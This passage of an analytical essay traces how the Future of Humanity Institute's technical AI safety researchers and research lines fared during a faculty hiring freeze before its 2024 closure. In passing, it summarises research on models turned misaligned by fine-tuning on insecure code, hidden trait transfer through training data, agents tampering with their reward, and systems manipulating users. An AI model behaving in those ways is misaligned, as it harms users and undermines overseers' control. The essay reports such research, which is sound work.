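Sandberg writes that FHI created the programme because applicants for its ordinary jobs were often too focused on narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their work with anyone else's. Scholars had two years to learn to make those connections. They also worked with senior researchers. Evans, for example, built TruthfulQA with two scholars. An institute that loses its scholars while keeping its senior staff can still publish, but it has fewer people on each project and nobody in training to take over a line of research when the person who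 started it leaves.

The programme was well funded when recruitment stopped. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records two grants totalling £1.3 million in May 2020, eight months before the programme could no longer recruit. At the top salary in FHI's advert, the grants would have covered the basic pay of about 17 scholars for two years, or somewhat fewer after pension contributions and overheads.

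By the time Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, the recruitment programme he ran had gone seven months without recruits and had received a new grant that spring. jtm does not say who wrote the resignation letter that blamed the relationship with the faculty, but the month and the way it circulated among staff match Cotton-Barratt's.

Ough, who read the letter, describes it as gentle and conciliatory. Besides complaining about delegation and Bostrom's priorities, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom was reluctant to invest in communicating with his staff. He told Ough in 2024 that he had hoped the letter would help FHI become "the best version of itself". Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and attributed it to the effective altruism movement's habit of extreme openness.

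The letter can't have caused the freeze, which was already more than half a year old, but it may have prolonged it. Bostrom's estimate that the letter set FHI back by about a year is plausible, since the faculty could now read a senior insider's view that he, as director, had neglected the relationship. But Bostrom also had an interest in blaming the letter rather than the conduct it described. The letter is useful evidence about the cause of the freeze because Cotton-Barratt, who was writing to colleagues and allies, had no obvious reason to excuse the faculty and still placed much of the responsibility inside FHI.

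His resignation shows how hard it is to tell which departures the freeze caused. The freeze had taken away the main part of his job, but his criticisms were of how Bostrom ran the institute, and some of them would have applied without it. jtm's case is similar. After a few months, jtm went part-time at FHI to work for another organisation with a more coherent strategy and more concrete projects, and later left FHI altogether. jtm cites a lack of management, support and strategy at FHI and, by the end, a wish not to be associated with it. jtm does not mention the freeze, though an institute that could not hire managers or plan beyond its existing grants was poorly placed to provide management, support or strategy. When asked, jtm said that colleagues had also often left because they found something better.

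## What became of each technical line, with dates

FHI's technical researchers left over several years for different places. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Kulveit were running new groups by mid-2022. Michael Cohen was in California by the time FHI closed in 2024, while Eric Drexler and Lewis Hammond stayed until the end. The exact dates when Owain Evans and Ryan Carey left are unclear. Of the six lines of research FHI was known for, five continued in some form after the institute closed. The sixth had lapsed before the 2020 hiring freeze, when Evans changed subject.

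| Researcher | Position at FHI | A late technical work from those years | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | Salaried | Agents that learn human values (2020) | By February 2022 | Aligned AI, a company in Oxford |
| Jan Kulveit | Salaried | Unclear | 2022, exact date unclear | Charles University, Prague |
| Owain Evans | Salaried | Models that state their confidence (2022) | Unclear | Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley |
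| Eric Drexler | Salaried | The "open agency" model (2023) | At the closure | Independent writing |
| Ryan Carey | Researcher, then DPhil student | Human control of AI systems (2023) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Michael Cohen | DPhil student | Agents that tamper with their reward (2022) | By April 2024 | University of California, Berkeley |
| Lewis Hammond | DPhil student | Causal models of games (2023) | At the closure | Cooperative AI Foundation |

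The freeze affected salaried staff and students differently. Carey took his DPhil in statistics, Cohen in engineering and Hammond in computer science, so other Oxford departments admitted and supervised them. The Faculty of Philosophy could stop FHI from hiring, but it had no control over whether students in other departments finished their theses. Students also leave when their degrees end, with or without a freeze. The freeze could still leave these students with fewer colleagues, and later students might find no scholarship at FHI.

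Armstrong explained his move publicly and in some detail. For most of the others, only the dates are clear, and a departure after 2020 is not evidence that the freeze caused it.

### Technical papers by year

An annual survey of AI safety research, written to help donors choose between organisations, listed 23 items under FHI for 2020 and seven for 2021. Six of the 2020 items and three of the 2021 items meet the narrow definition of technical work.

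| Year | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Kovařík and Carey | When a debate between AI systems favours the truthful side |
| 2020 | Carey and colleagues | Which incentives lead a system to manipulate people |
| 2020 | Armstrong and colleagues | Agents that can influence what they learn about human values |
| 2020 | Cohen and Hutter | Why an agent that explores everything will fall into every trap |
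| 2020 | Cohen and Hutter | A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor |
| 2020 | Nguyen and Christiano | An explanation of Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI safely |
| 2021 | Cohen and colleagues | Cautious imitation of a human |
| 2021 | Lin, Hilton and Evans | TruthfulQA |
| 2021 | Hammond and colleagues | Causal diagrams for games with several players |

Technical output seems to have halved in the first year of the freeze. FHI's total fell further, from 23 papers to 7, but largely because the governance team had left and the survey listed its nine papers separately. With those included, the total fell to 16, a drop of less than a third. The governance team's departure therefore can't account for the drop in technical papers.

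With numbers this small, though, one or two decisions about what to count change the result. The item by Nguyen and Christiano explains somebody else's research plan, and without it the 2020 figure is five. The survey also assigned each paper to its first author's organisation. *Agent Incentives*, which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt and others at DeepMind and which came out in February 2021, lists Everitt first, so it did not count for FHI. Including it would raise the 2021 figure to four. The same correction might also add papers to 2020, so the true fall could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

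The survey is also one person's selection, and it left out Drexler's 2021 FHI report on how AI systems could store knowledge in a form between human language and the internal signals of a neural network. The survey's author complained in 2021 that FHI had not shared any information about hiring or departures, so the survey was an outsider's view.

Publication dates are a poor guide to when people did the work. Cohen's and Hammond's 2021 papers both appeared in February, a couple of months after the hiring freeze began, so they must have done most of that research before it. The debate paper in the 2020 list dates from the very end of 2019, and the survey had missed it the first time.

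After 2021, the best available guide is papers' affiliation lines, but these often list only "University of Oxford", which does not distinguish FHI from the rest of the university. FHI's people produced at least three technical papers in 2022. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to express its confidence in words. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with the process that gives it reward. Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt worked out when information is valuable to a decision-maker who has several decisions to make. At least two more papers followed in 2023, one led by Hammond and one by Carey. These counts are minimums, and the papers were not chosen the way the survey's author chose those for 2020 and 2021, so they can't show whether the downward trend continued.

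A count for 2024 would mean little, because FHI was open for only fifteen weeks of that year. In July, three months after the closure, Carey published another paper on the value of information, written with Sanghack Lee and the Oxford statistician Robin Evans. He must have begun it while FHI was still open.

These counts show a small technical output that depended heavily on a few people, but they do not show it stopping in 2020 or at any other point before the closure. A citation study by Riedel and Deibel, covering 2016 to 2020, found a similar imbalance before the freeze. FHI led the field by a wide margin in citations for strategic and other non-technical work on AI safety, but its showing in technical work was only respectable.

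Junior people did much of this technical work. Cohen led two of the 2020 papers as a student. The first authors in 2021 were Cohen, Hammond and Stephanie Lin, none of whom were senior staff. The technical work was therefore fairly safe from the freeze at first, but became vulnerable once those students and scholars finished.

### TruthfulQA and the group that followed it

TruthfulQA is the best example of important technical work from after the freeze began. Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans published it in September 2021. Lin and Evans were at Oxford, but Hilton was at OpenAI, not FHI. The main tests used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, so the experiments can't be older than that, and at least the later part of the work fell within the freeze.

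The benchmark's 817 questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law and finance. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers tried a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded most of the questions it answered correctly. They used what they learned to write a second batch, which they did not test in advance. A model answers in a sentence or two, and people judge whether the answer is true. A model could score perfectly for truth by declining to comment, so the judges also rate whether each answer is informative.

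The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models were usually less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, although in 2021 making models larger improved their scores on almost everything else. The paper's explanation was that language models learn to imitate what people write, and larger models imitate common mistakes more faithfully too.

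The pattern also appeared in the second batch of questions and in models other than GPT-3, which counts against the objection that the questions were picked because GPT-3 failed them. It disappeared when the questions were rewritten as ordinary trivia with the same form, on which larger models did better. The misconceptions, rather than the style of question, therefore seem to have caused the pattern.

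Three people could do this with access to a company's model and without any new appointments. The group's prospects were worse, because FHI would soon be unable to recruit junior colleagues like Lin.

In October 2021 Evans and several co-authors followed TruthfulQA with *Truthful AI*, a long report on what standards of truthfulness society should demand from AI systems. They preferred a rule against negligent falsehoods to one against lying, because judging negligence doesn't require deciding what an AI system intends. The work was mostly conceptual and concerned with governance. In the summer of 2022 two alignment researchers, Thomas and Eli, described Truthful AI as a single research project of about ten people and listed it separately from FHI in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*.

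Truthful AI later became the name of a non-profit in Berkeley that Evans leads. He may have left FHI well before the closure or only shortly before it, and his reason is unclear. In September 2023 he still gave the University of Oxford as his affiliation on a paper about the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer the same question the other way round. But most of his co-authors on that paper were elsewhere, and researchers sometimes keep listing an affiliation after leaving the job. By early 2025 his papers listed Truthful AI and Berkeley instead.

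Evans's later group has produced more prominent work than any technical research at FHI. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

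In July 2025 the group reported a related effect called subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the preference. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided both models started from the same underlying model. Hilton, who had worked on TruthfulQA, was again a co-author.

Research on truthfulness continued until at least 2023, when Evans helped develop a way to detect a model's lies by asking it unrelated follow-up questions. Since then he has worked more on the unexpected effects of training, which follows naturally from the truthfulness work but is not quite the same problem.

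Evans's earlier line at FHI, on inferring values from people's biased behaviour, ended when he changed subject. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 list of FHI papers includes anything by him on it. The freeze did not cause this, because Evans was still employed at FHI when he made the change. Other researchers kept working on the problem. In 2021, for example, Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed a way to learn what people want from the decisions they make under uncertainty, but they were not continuing Evans's project.

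### Armstrong and Aligned AI

Armstrong's departure is the best documented. ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong*, an entry in a directory for journalists, lists him as a fellow in AI and machine learning at FHI from 2020 to 2022. FHI had hired him in 2011, so the 2020 date is either a mistake or the start of his last appointment. The 2022 end date fits the other records.

Armstrong's new company, Aligned AI, dates from 13 December 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*. It launched in February 2022, and EA Forum's *Aligned AI* lists his announcement, "Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI", under 17 February. His co-founder, Rebecca Gorman, became its chief executive. In *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an interview with the university's entrepreneurship programme, EnSpire Oxford, she names Armstrong among the impressive people she was glad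 to have brought onto the team. That may mean she began the company before he committed to it.

Two weeks after the launch, Armstrong answered questions about the company online and repeated the case for founding it. He believed that AI safety research was stuck on one central problem, how to extend values from one context to another, and that solving it would be "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. Few people were working on it, and he thought he had made progress. He also thought that somebody had to get a solution to the people building powerful AI. The company therefore planned to sell alignment as a service for the limited AI systems of the day, so that the methods would already be in wide use before anyone built a far more capable system.

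Nothing in that case refers to Oxford, FHI or the freeze. The freeze may still have mattered to him, since a founder trying to attract staff and customers has little reason to complain about his last employer. But his plan to sell software services was reason enough to leave, because a philosophy faculty would have been a strange place to run that business even if it had let FHI hire freely.

Gorman told Fortune (2023) that she met Armstrong when he gave a talk about how an AI system will misjudge what people want if it can only observe what they do, a subject they both cared about. The meeting led to joint research and eventually to the company, and they had published together by September 2021. Armstrong had worked on this problem at FHI, and in this respect the company continued his earlier research.

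Armstrong's last major FHI paper on reward learning was *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), written with researchers at DeepMind. An agent that learns its goals while it acts may be able to affect what it learns, for example by steering its human teacher towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Armstrong and his co-authors defined two conditions that would prevent this. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent can't push what it expects to learn in any particular direction, and "uninfluenceable" if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that its actions don't change. They proved that the conditions are broadly equivalent, and showed that an agent without them may choose an action certain to leave it worse off.

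At Aligned AI, Stuart Armstrong turned to what happens when an AI system's picture of the world changes. He described the research in September 2022 on the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, whose host introduced him as formerly a senior researcher at FHI. He uses "model splintering" for cases where a system has learned a goal in terms of certain features, and those features are no longer well defined in its new picture of the world. Energy is a benign example, because physicists had a concept of it before relativity and kept a recognisable version afterwards. He calls the task of carrying an AI system's old goal sensibly into the new picture "concept extrapolation".

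The company's first benchmark used pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". Since the expression and the word always agree, a system trained on these pictures could learn to recognise either one. It then sees pictures in which they disagree. The system should detect this and produce both candidate rules, so that a person or another procedure can choose between them.

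Armstrong told AXRP that he had begun with pictures because the theory seemed far enough along to need practical results. He already had a mathematical version of model splintering, based on category theory, but it was so general that he could easily construct cases where extrapolation worked and cases where it failed. He thought the question of which kind the real world contains was much more experimental than theoretical. He and his colleagues were trying to extend the method to agents that learn by reward.

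Thomas, who wrote most of the 2022 overview, liked that Armstrong was tackling a fundamental problem. But he could not see how to apply the method to an ordinary deep learning system, because a correct description of human goals does not by itself give a trained network those goals. Others who read the launch announcement asked what had changed to make Armstrong so optimistic. Armstrong replied mainly that the problem was central and that he had already worked out several key concepts.

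Thomas and Eli put the company's size in 2022 at two to five researchers. Companies House still listed it as active in 2024, and its work had broadened by then. The posts listed beside Armstrong's *[Link] Aligned AI AMA* (2022) include one on using a language model to screen out attempts to misuse ChatGPT and one applying his ideas to CoinRun, a simple video game. In another, "Go home GPT-4o, you're drunk" (spring 2025), Armstrong and Gorman interpret emergent misalignment, which Evans's group had just discovered, as a loosening of the model's inhibitions. Armstrong and Evans, former colleagues at FHI, were thus working on the same phenomenon at separate organisations three years after Armstrong had left.

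In August 2025 Aligned AI (2025) announced "AI chaperones", a way to use one language model to check a person's conversation with a chatbot for signs of a parasocial relationship, a one-sided attachment like those people form with celebrities. Emma Rath, Armstrong and Gorman wrote the paper on the method, and *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) cites it. In November 2025 the company was promoting a podcast in which Gorman discusses AI companions, regulation and technology companies' secrecy.

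Armstrong's line of research therefore moved before the closure and was still producing work in 2025, but it is less clear that it is still the same line. In 2022 he had said that confidence in a solution would have to come from theorems about how an algorithm works, not only from observing its behaviour. A chaperone monitors behaviour, and is closer to the company's earlier screening of ChatGPT prompts than to the mathematics of reward learning he did at FHI.

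### The causal work that FHI shared with DeepMind

By the summer of 2022, Thomas and Eli thought that FHI had one main technical agenda left, the Causal Incentives group that it ran jointly with DeepMind. They put the group at about three people, in an institute of about 20. The total was a guess, but it agrees well with a rough estimate of 15 to 20 based on FHI's earlier spending. FHI probably had more than three technical researchers overall, since their overview does not mention Cohen or Drexler in its account of FHI, and they admitted that they knew little about academic alignment research.

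They dated the group to 2021, but Carey had published *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* with DeepMind researchers in January 2020. One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts to a reader and is rewarded for clicks. Such a system can gain by changing the reader's opinions. If its designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate, previously trained model predicts, it no longer gains from changing them.

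Hammond extended the causal diagrams to situations with several decision-makers. Games are usually written as a table or tree of moves and payoffs, which grows quickly and hides which factors influence which. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors drew the game as a causal network so they could break it into smaller games and solve those separately. They hoped this would eventually help identify when an AI system has an incentive to deceive another player. A longer paper in 2023, *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, added a way to work out what would happen if somebody intervened in a game, and what would have happened in a past game if somebody had intervened.

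In the same year Carey and Everitt published *Human Control*, on how to define whether people can shut a system down. They distinguished a system that always follows a shutdown instruction from one that only ensures that people can give it. Like Hammond's paper, *Human Control* was technical work by an Oxford researcher, published more than two years into the freeze.

The causal research is the clearest example of a technical line that was still in Oxford in 2024. It was much less vulnerable than the others because it was also based at DeepMind from the start, and Everitt and his colleagues there could continue it whatever happened to FHI. In 2022 they published a causal definition of an agent and a procedure for finding agents in data. In early 2024 Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model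 of its surroundings.

It is unclear what Carey did after his DPhil. Hammond works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. He led a large February 2025 report on the risks of many advanced AI systems interacting, including collusion and conflict, which are close to the subject of his FHI papers. His later work on how a weaker system can check a stronger one's claims still had an Oxford affiliation because his ties to the computer science department did not depend on FHI.

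### Cohen's cautious agents

Cohen's work at Oxford began with a theorem, developed with Hutter, who was at DeepMind and the Australian National University, about agents that are guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy in any world. Such an agent has to keep trying new things to be sure that its strategy is the best. If the world contains a trap, meaning an action that does irreversible harm, the agent will therefore eventually fall into it with probability 1. To be safe in an unfamiliar world, an agent must give up the guarantee or have help.

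Their answer in 2020 was the pessimistic agent with a mentor. Cohen's 2021 paper, with Hutter and Neel Nanda, applied similar caution to imitation. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it is copying. For each action it uses the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the person what to do. In symbols, if the plausible models assign action *a* the probabilities p₁(a), p₂(a) and so on, the imitator takes *a* with probability

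minᵢ pᵢ(a),

and asks for help with probability 1 − Σₐ minᵢ pᵢ(a).

Suppose there are two actions and two plausible models, one giving them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. As it learns, the models that are still plausible agree more closely and it asks less often. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the true model does, which limits how likely it is to do something catastrophic that the person would almost never do. The method also needs enough computing power to keep track of the models.

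Cohen finished his doctorate and moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where he was working by April 2024 and continued this line of research. In October 2024 he, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Russell published a paper on a common method for keeping a trained agent close to human behaviour. The method penalises the agent for departing from a model that imitates people. They showed that the penalty can fail in unfamiliar situations, where an uncertain imitator may treat almost any action as something a person might do. Their proposed theoretical remedy uses a cautious imitator of the kind Cohen had studied in Oxford.

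Finishing his DPhil is enough to explain Cohen's move without the freeze. The dates don't show whether he would have wanted a post at FHI if it had been able to offer him one.

### Drexler and Kulveit

Drexler continued to develop the argument of *Reframing Superintelligence* in his last years at FHI, and *The Open Agency Model* (2023) applied it to language models. In this model, some systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, people would choose between the plans, and separate systems would carry out limited tasks and check the results. Each system could be very capable without having long-term goals or control over the whole.

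Drexler's line of work was still at Oxford in 2024, and since the closure he has published further essays on the subject in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. His work depended less on an institute than the other lines did, because one person can write essays without students, engineers or much computing power. It is therefore poor evidence that FHI still had a functioning technical group in its last year.

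Kulveit's line is harder to trace because the 2020 and 2021 lists include no technical paper by him. In a 2018 essay he had argued that a human mind is better understood as many interacting parts than as one agent with consistent goals, and that this complicates any attempt to align AI with what a person wants. In June 2022 he announced Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group at Charles University in Prague. Its subject, systems made up of many people and AI agents, continued that of the essay.

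In January 2025 Kulveit and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government as AI replaces human labour and institutions no longer need people's cooperation, even if no AI system tries to seize power. By the narrow definition, the paper is more conceptual than technical. Kulveit may have left Oxford because of his trouble with the university over the COVID-19 grant in 2020, but a wish to build a group in his own country would explain the move just as well.

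## Whether the researchers would have left without the freeze

Armstrong and Kulveit both left salaried technical posts at FHI during the freeze, and Evans may have done so too. But people had always left FHI, and any of the three might have left even if it had been able to hire freely. The freeze caused only the departures between the end of 2020 and the closure that would not have happened without it, and the loss of any technical researchers who would have joined in those years.

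Suppose that L technical researchers left in that period and A joined, and that L₀ and A₀ are the same numbers for an imaginary FHI without a freeze. By April 2024 the real group was smaller than the imaginary one by

(L − L₀) + (A₀ − A).

The first bracket is the excess departures and the second is the missing recruits. L is two or three, depending on when Evans left, so the excess can't be more than three people. A is zero as far as anyone has recorded, not counting people who already had offers. The other two numbers are guesses, best based on FHI's own history and a similar research group elsewhere. The sum excludes DPhil students, whose places did not depend on the freeze.

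### Who left before the freeze

Daniel Dewey, FHI's second technical hire, stayed for at least two years. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology, records that he joined in 2012, and Sandberg reproduces a bingo card of common FHI phrases that Dewey made for his colleagues in October 2014. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) introduced himself as the program officer in charge of that subject at Open Philanthropy, the institute's main funder.

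Nick Beckstead had also moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy. He was a research fellow at FHI from June 2013 to November 2014, and later investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to FHI. He was not a technical researcher, but his case shows that Open Philanthropy was hiring from FHI as well as funding it.

Jan Leike left much faster. He joined FHI in 2016 after a PhD in machine learning, and said in 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) that he was a postdoc there for about six months before he went to DeepMind. He had chosen FHI because he wanted to do theoretical research, as he had in his PhD. He then decided that experiments were more valuable, partly because few people were doing them and partly because he found theory harder, so DeepMind was "a better place for me to be".

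In that interview, Leike said he liked that DeepMind had research engineers to implement models and make them work, which left researchers free to think about the larger questions. He also had two famous professors sitting across from his desk. He did not complain about Oxford, its pay or its administrators. DeepMind was still building its technical safety team, and all three of its founders interviewed him. FHI could not have matched this in 2016, even though it was free to hire then. By 2021 he had moved again, to OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours.

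His departure did FHI less harm than it might have. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* records that he stayed on as a research associate. The two organisations' safety researchers met every week and held monthly seminars alternately in Oxford and London. A photograph in Sandberg's report shows him at a discussion of AI safety in FHI's seminar room in January 2018.

FHI hired at least four people for technical AI safety between 2011 and 2016: Armstrong, Dewey, Evans and Leike. Two of them had left by 2017, one for a company and one for a funder. L₀ is therefore unlikely to be zero. AI companies and philanthropists were already competing for FHI's small technical staff years before the freeze, and both had far more money by 2021.

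Before the freeze, however, FHI could try to replace technical researchers who left. Three other people left in 2016, but FHI still reported that it had grown by a third, to around 24 people including associates and support staff. It hired seven people that year, including Leike. Few of them did technical work, but Kulveit arrived in 2018, and Hammond in 2019 as a student.

### The comparison with Berkeley

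The closest comparison to an FHI without a freeze is probably the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, founded it in 2016. It worked on some of the same problems as Armstrong and Evans, especially how a machine can learn people's preferences from their behavior. Its budget was also similar to FHI's. It spent $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019, and planned to spend about $2.15 million in 2020. At the start of 2020 it had enough cash and pledges for roughly two more years, and FHI was not short of money then either.

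Researchers also left Berkeley. Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on AI alignment as a student there, had finished his PhD by the end of 2020 and was moving to DeepMind. Several other prominent researchers there left or took a second job over the next few years.

| Researcher | Position at Berkeley | Year | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Fisac | PhD student | By 2020 | Princeton, as a professor |
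| Rohin Shah | PhD student | 2020 | DeepMind |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | PhD student | 2021 | MIT, as a professor |
| Adam Gleave | PhD student | 2022 | FAR AI, a non-profit he co-founded |
| Anca Dragan | Professor | 2024 | Google DeepMind, while keeping her professorship |

The list is incomplete and favours well-known people, but it still shows that a centre with no long freeze also lost some of its best researchers. Two of the five went to the same company, and two stayed in universities.

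The Berkeley centre replaced them through its university, where the computer science department takes new PhD students every year. They stay for about five years, so a research group that loses its graduates each summer has new students each autumn. Cassidy Laidlaw was already publishing with Russell in 2021. Erik Jenner began his doctorate in 2022 and two years later led a study of whether a chess-playing neural network looks ahead at future moves. The centre could also hire more senior people, including Michael Cohen, who came from Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher when FHI could hardly have made him an offer.

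Some of the work Shah began as a student also continued after he left. In 2019 he and his colleagues had pointed out that the state of a room or a field is evidence of what people want. A robot that finds a fence in the woods can infer that somebody wanted it there, even if the robot never saw anyone build it. Their method worked out which past actions could have led to the present scene, but only in very simple simulated worlds. In 2021 David Lindner, Shah and others extended it to more realistic ones, where nobody can calculate every possible history exactly. That year Shah also led a competition with Berkeley researchers in which AI systems had to carry out vaguely specified tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as building an attractive waterfall. He kept working with his former colleagues, as Leike did with his at FHI.

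The comparison is loose, though, because Russell has tenure in a department where AI is a central subject. FHI was in a philosophy faculty, and none of its technical researchers could admit PhD students in philosophy to work on neural networks. Even without the freeze, FHI would have had to advertise a post, wait for the faculty and persuade someone to accept a contract of two or three years, so it would probably have replaced people more slowly than Berkeley did.

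Most of the people who left Berkeley were students who had finished their degrees. Their counterparts at FHI are Cohen and Hammond, but Armstrong had been at FHI for a decade and Evans for at least six years. Berkeley had few people like them, so we can infer little from its record about how often an established researcher on a fixed-term contract leaves. Dragan is the closest case, but as a professor she could take a job at Google without giving up her position at the university.

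### Pay, computers and the general drift to industry

AI researchers were leaving other universities too in these years. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*, 41% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2011 and about as many stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) puts industry's share in 2004 at about a fifth. The shift was well under way before the freeze and did not suddenly speed up in 2020.

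These figures are for people choosing a first job after a doctorate, so they fit FHI's students better than Armstrong. He had already turned down other careers to spend ten years in a philosophy faculty, and was presumably harder for a company to tempt than the average graduate.

Studies of people who already have academic jobs are more relevant. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, 2024) identified roughly 200 AI professors at North American universities who moved to companies, fully or in part, between 2004 and 2018. It found that students at the universities that lost professors founded fewer AI start-ups than students at universities that did not.

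In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked researchers' careers through the affiliations on their papers. Researchers who worked on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, were more likely to move to industry, as were those whose papers were cited more. By that measure, Evans, who was testing language models by 2021, was the member of FHI's salaried technical staff most likely to be recruited by a company. Companies had less obvious reason to pay for Armstrong's mathematical work on reward learning or Drexler's essays.

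DeepMind paid far more than FHI. The New York Times reported in 2017 that DeepMind's staff costs for the previous year, when Leike joined, were $138 million for about 400 employees. That is $345,000 each, or roughly £250,000, whereas FHI's advert offered early-career researchers between £32,000 and £37,000. The DeepMind figure includes taxes, pensions and the pay of some very senior people, so an ordinary researcher's salary was lower, but FHI still could not have closed the gap within Oxford's pay scales, even without the hiring freeze. The highest offers have since grown much larger. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though nobody at FHI was choosing between jobs on those terms in 2021.

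Computing power was the other attraction. Ahmed and his co-authors found that the average AI model from industry in 2021 was 29 times larger than the average academic one. For a 2024 paper, *$100K or 100 Days*, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that few had access to the most advanced chips. According to Stanford's 2025 report, companies produced nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024, compared with about 60% the year before.

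A shortage of computing power would have affected FHI's six lines of technical research unequally. It would have made little difference to Cohen's theorems or Carey's causal diagrams, and TruthfulQA needed only access to a company's model. Leike's experiments on learning from human feedback required training systems from scratch with engineers on hand. Without the freeze, FHI could have kept people who did theory or worked with existing models more easily than people who wanted to train new systems.

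### Testing the two explanations

If company recruitment emptied FHI, similar centres should have lost people at a similar rate, and most of FHI's leavers should have gone to companies. If the freeze was the cause, FHI should have failed to replace the people who left. Its departure rate should have matched that of other centres, or been somewhat higher if the freeze also drove people out.

The researchers' known destinations do not fit well with the idea that companies recruited them away. The only company among them is Armstrong's start-up, and none of the technical researchers is known to have left FHI for a large AI company after 2020, although Carey's next job is unclear. The one prominent FHI researcher who did so in this period, Allan Dafoe, worked on governance. DeepMind had hired Leike from FHI's technical staff before the freeze and hired Shah from Berkeley in the freeze's first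 months, so companies were certainly hiring people of this kind.

The researchers' later careers are not strong evidence that the freeze made them leave. Armstrong, Kulveit and Evans all went on to lead groups that could take on staff, as one would expect of researchers whose employer had stopped them from building a team. But people with freer employers did the same. Gleave, for example, left Berkeley to start a non-profit in 2022, the same year that Armstrong launched his company and Kulveit announced his group in Prague. It was a good year to start a group because there was plenty of philanthropic money for AI safety until FTX collapsed that autumn.

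Companies were therefore only one of several alternatives to an Oxford contract. A researcher who wanted to run a team could often get a grant to do it outside a university, with fewer rules and higher pay. Such offers would have tempted people even without the freeze, but less so if FHI could have offered them a team in Oxford, so some departures may have resulted from both the freeze and the outside offers. For example, someone might have accepted a grant in 2022 that they would have turned down if FHI could have hired two assistants for them. That departure would count among the excess departures, even though the person left for something attractive.

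Companies could also have hurt FHI by hiring people who had never worked there. A promising graduate who joined DeepMind or Anthropic in 2021 might otherwise have applied to Oxford. FHI already seemed to be limited more by talent than by money in 2019 and 2020, so A₀, the number of people whom an unfrozen FHI would have recruited, may be lower than its budget suggests. But able people still chose university posts in AI safety at Berkeley throughout the freeze, even though it is one of the places where technology companies recruit hardest. That is a reason not to set A₀ very low.

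### What four people can show

The rate of departure would be the decisive evidence if there had been more people. At the end of 2020, FHI had four salaried researchers with a known line of technical research: Armstrong, Evans, Kulveit and Drexler. Two or three of them left before the closure. Whether that is a lot depends on how likely each was to leave anyway. Since FHI extended only about 30% of contracts, one could put the chance as high as 70% over three years. For people like Armstrong and Drexler, who had both been there since 2011, about 20% seems more reasonable.

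If all four had the same chance of leaving, and decided independently, the probabilities work out as follows.

| Each person's chance of leaving | Exactly two of four leave | Exactly three of four leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 70% | 26% | 41% |

Suppose each researcher's chance of leaving was 50% without a freeze and the freeze raised it to 70%, which would be a large effect. If two left, the evidence slightly favours the view that the freeze made no difference, because that outcome is more likely at 50% than at 70%. If three left, it favours the view that the freeze drove people out, by a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Whether the count is two or three depends on when Evans left FHI, which is unclear, and the evidence is weak either way.

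Kulveit announced his group in Prague in June 2022, but Ough says he worked at FHI until 2023. The two jobs may have overlapped, in which case he left gradually, as Leike had. The four departures were also connected, since the group was less interesting to those who remained after Armstrong left.

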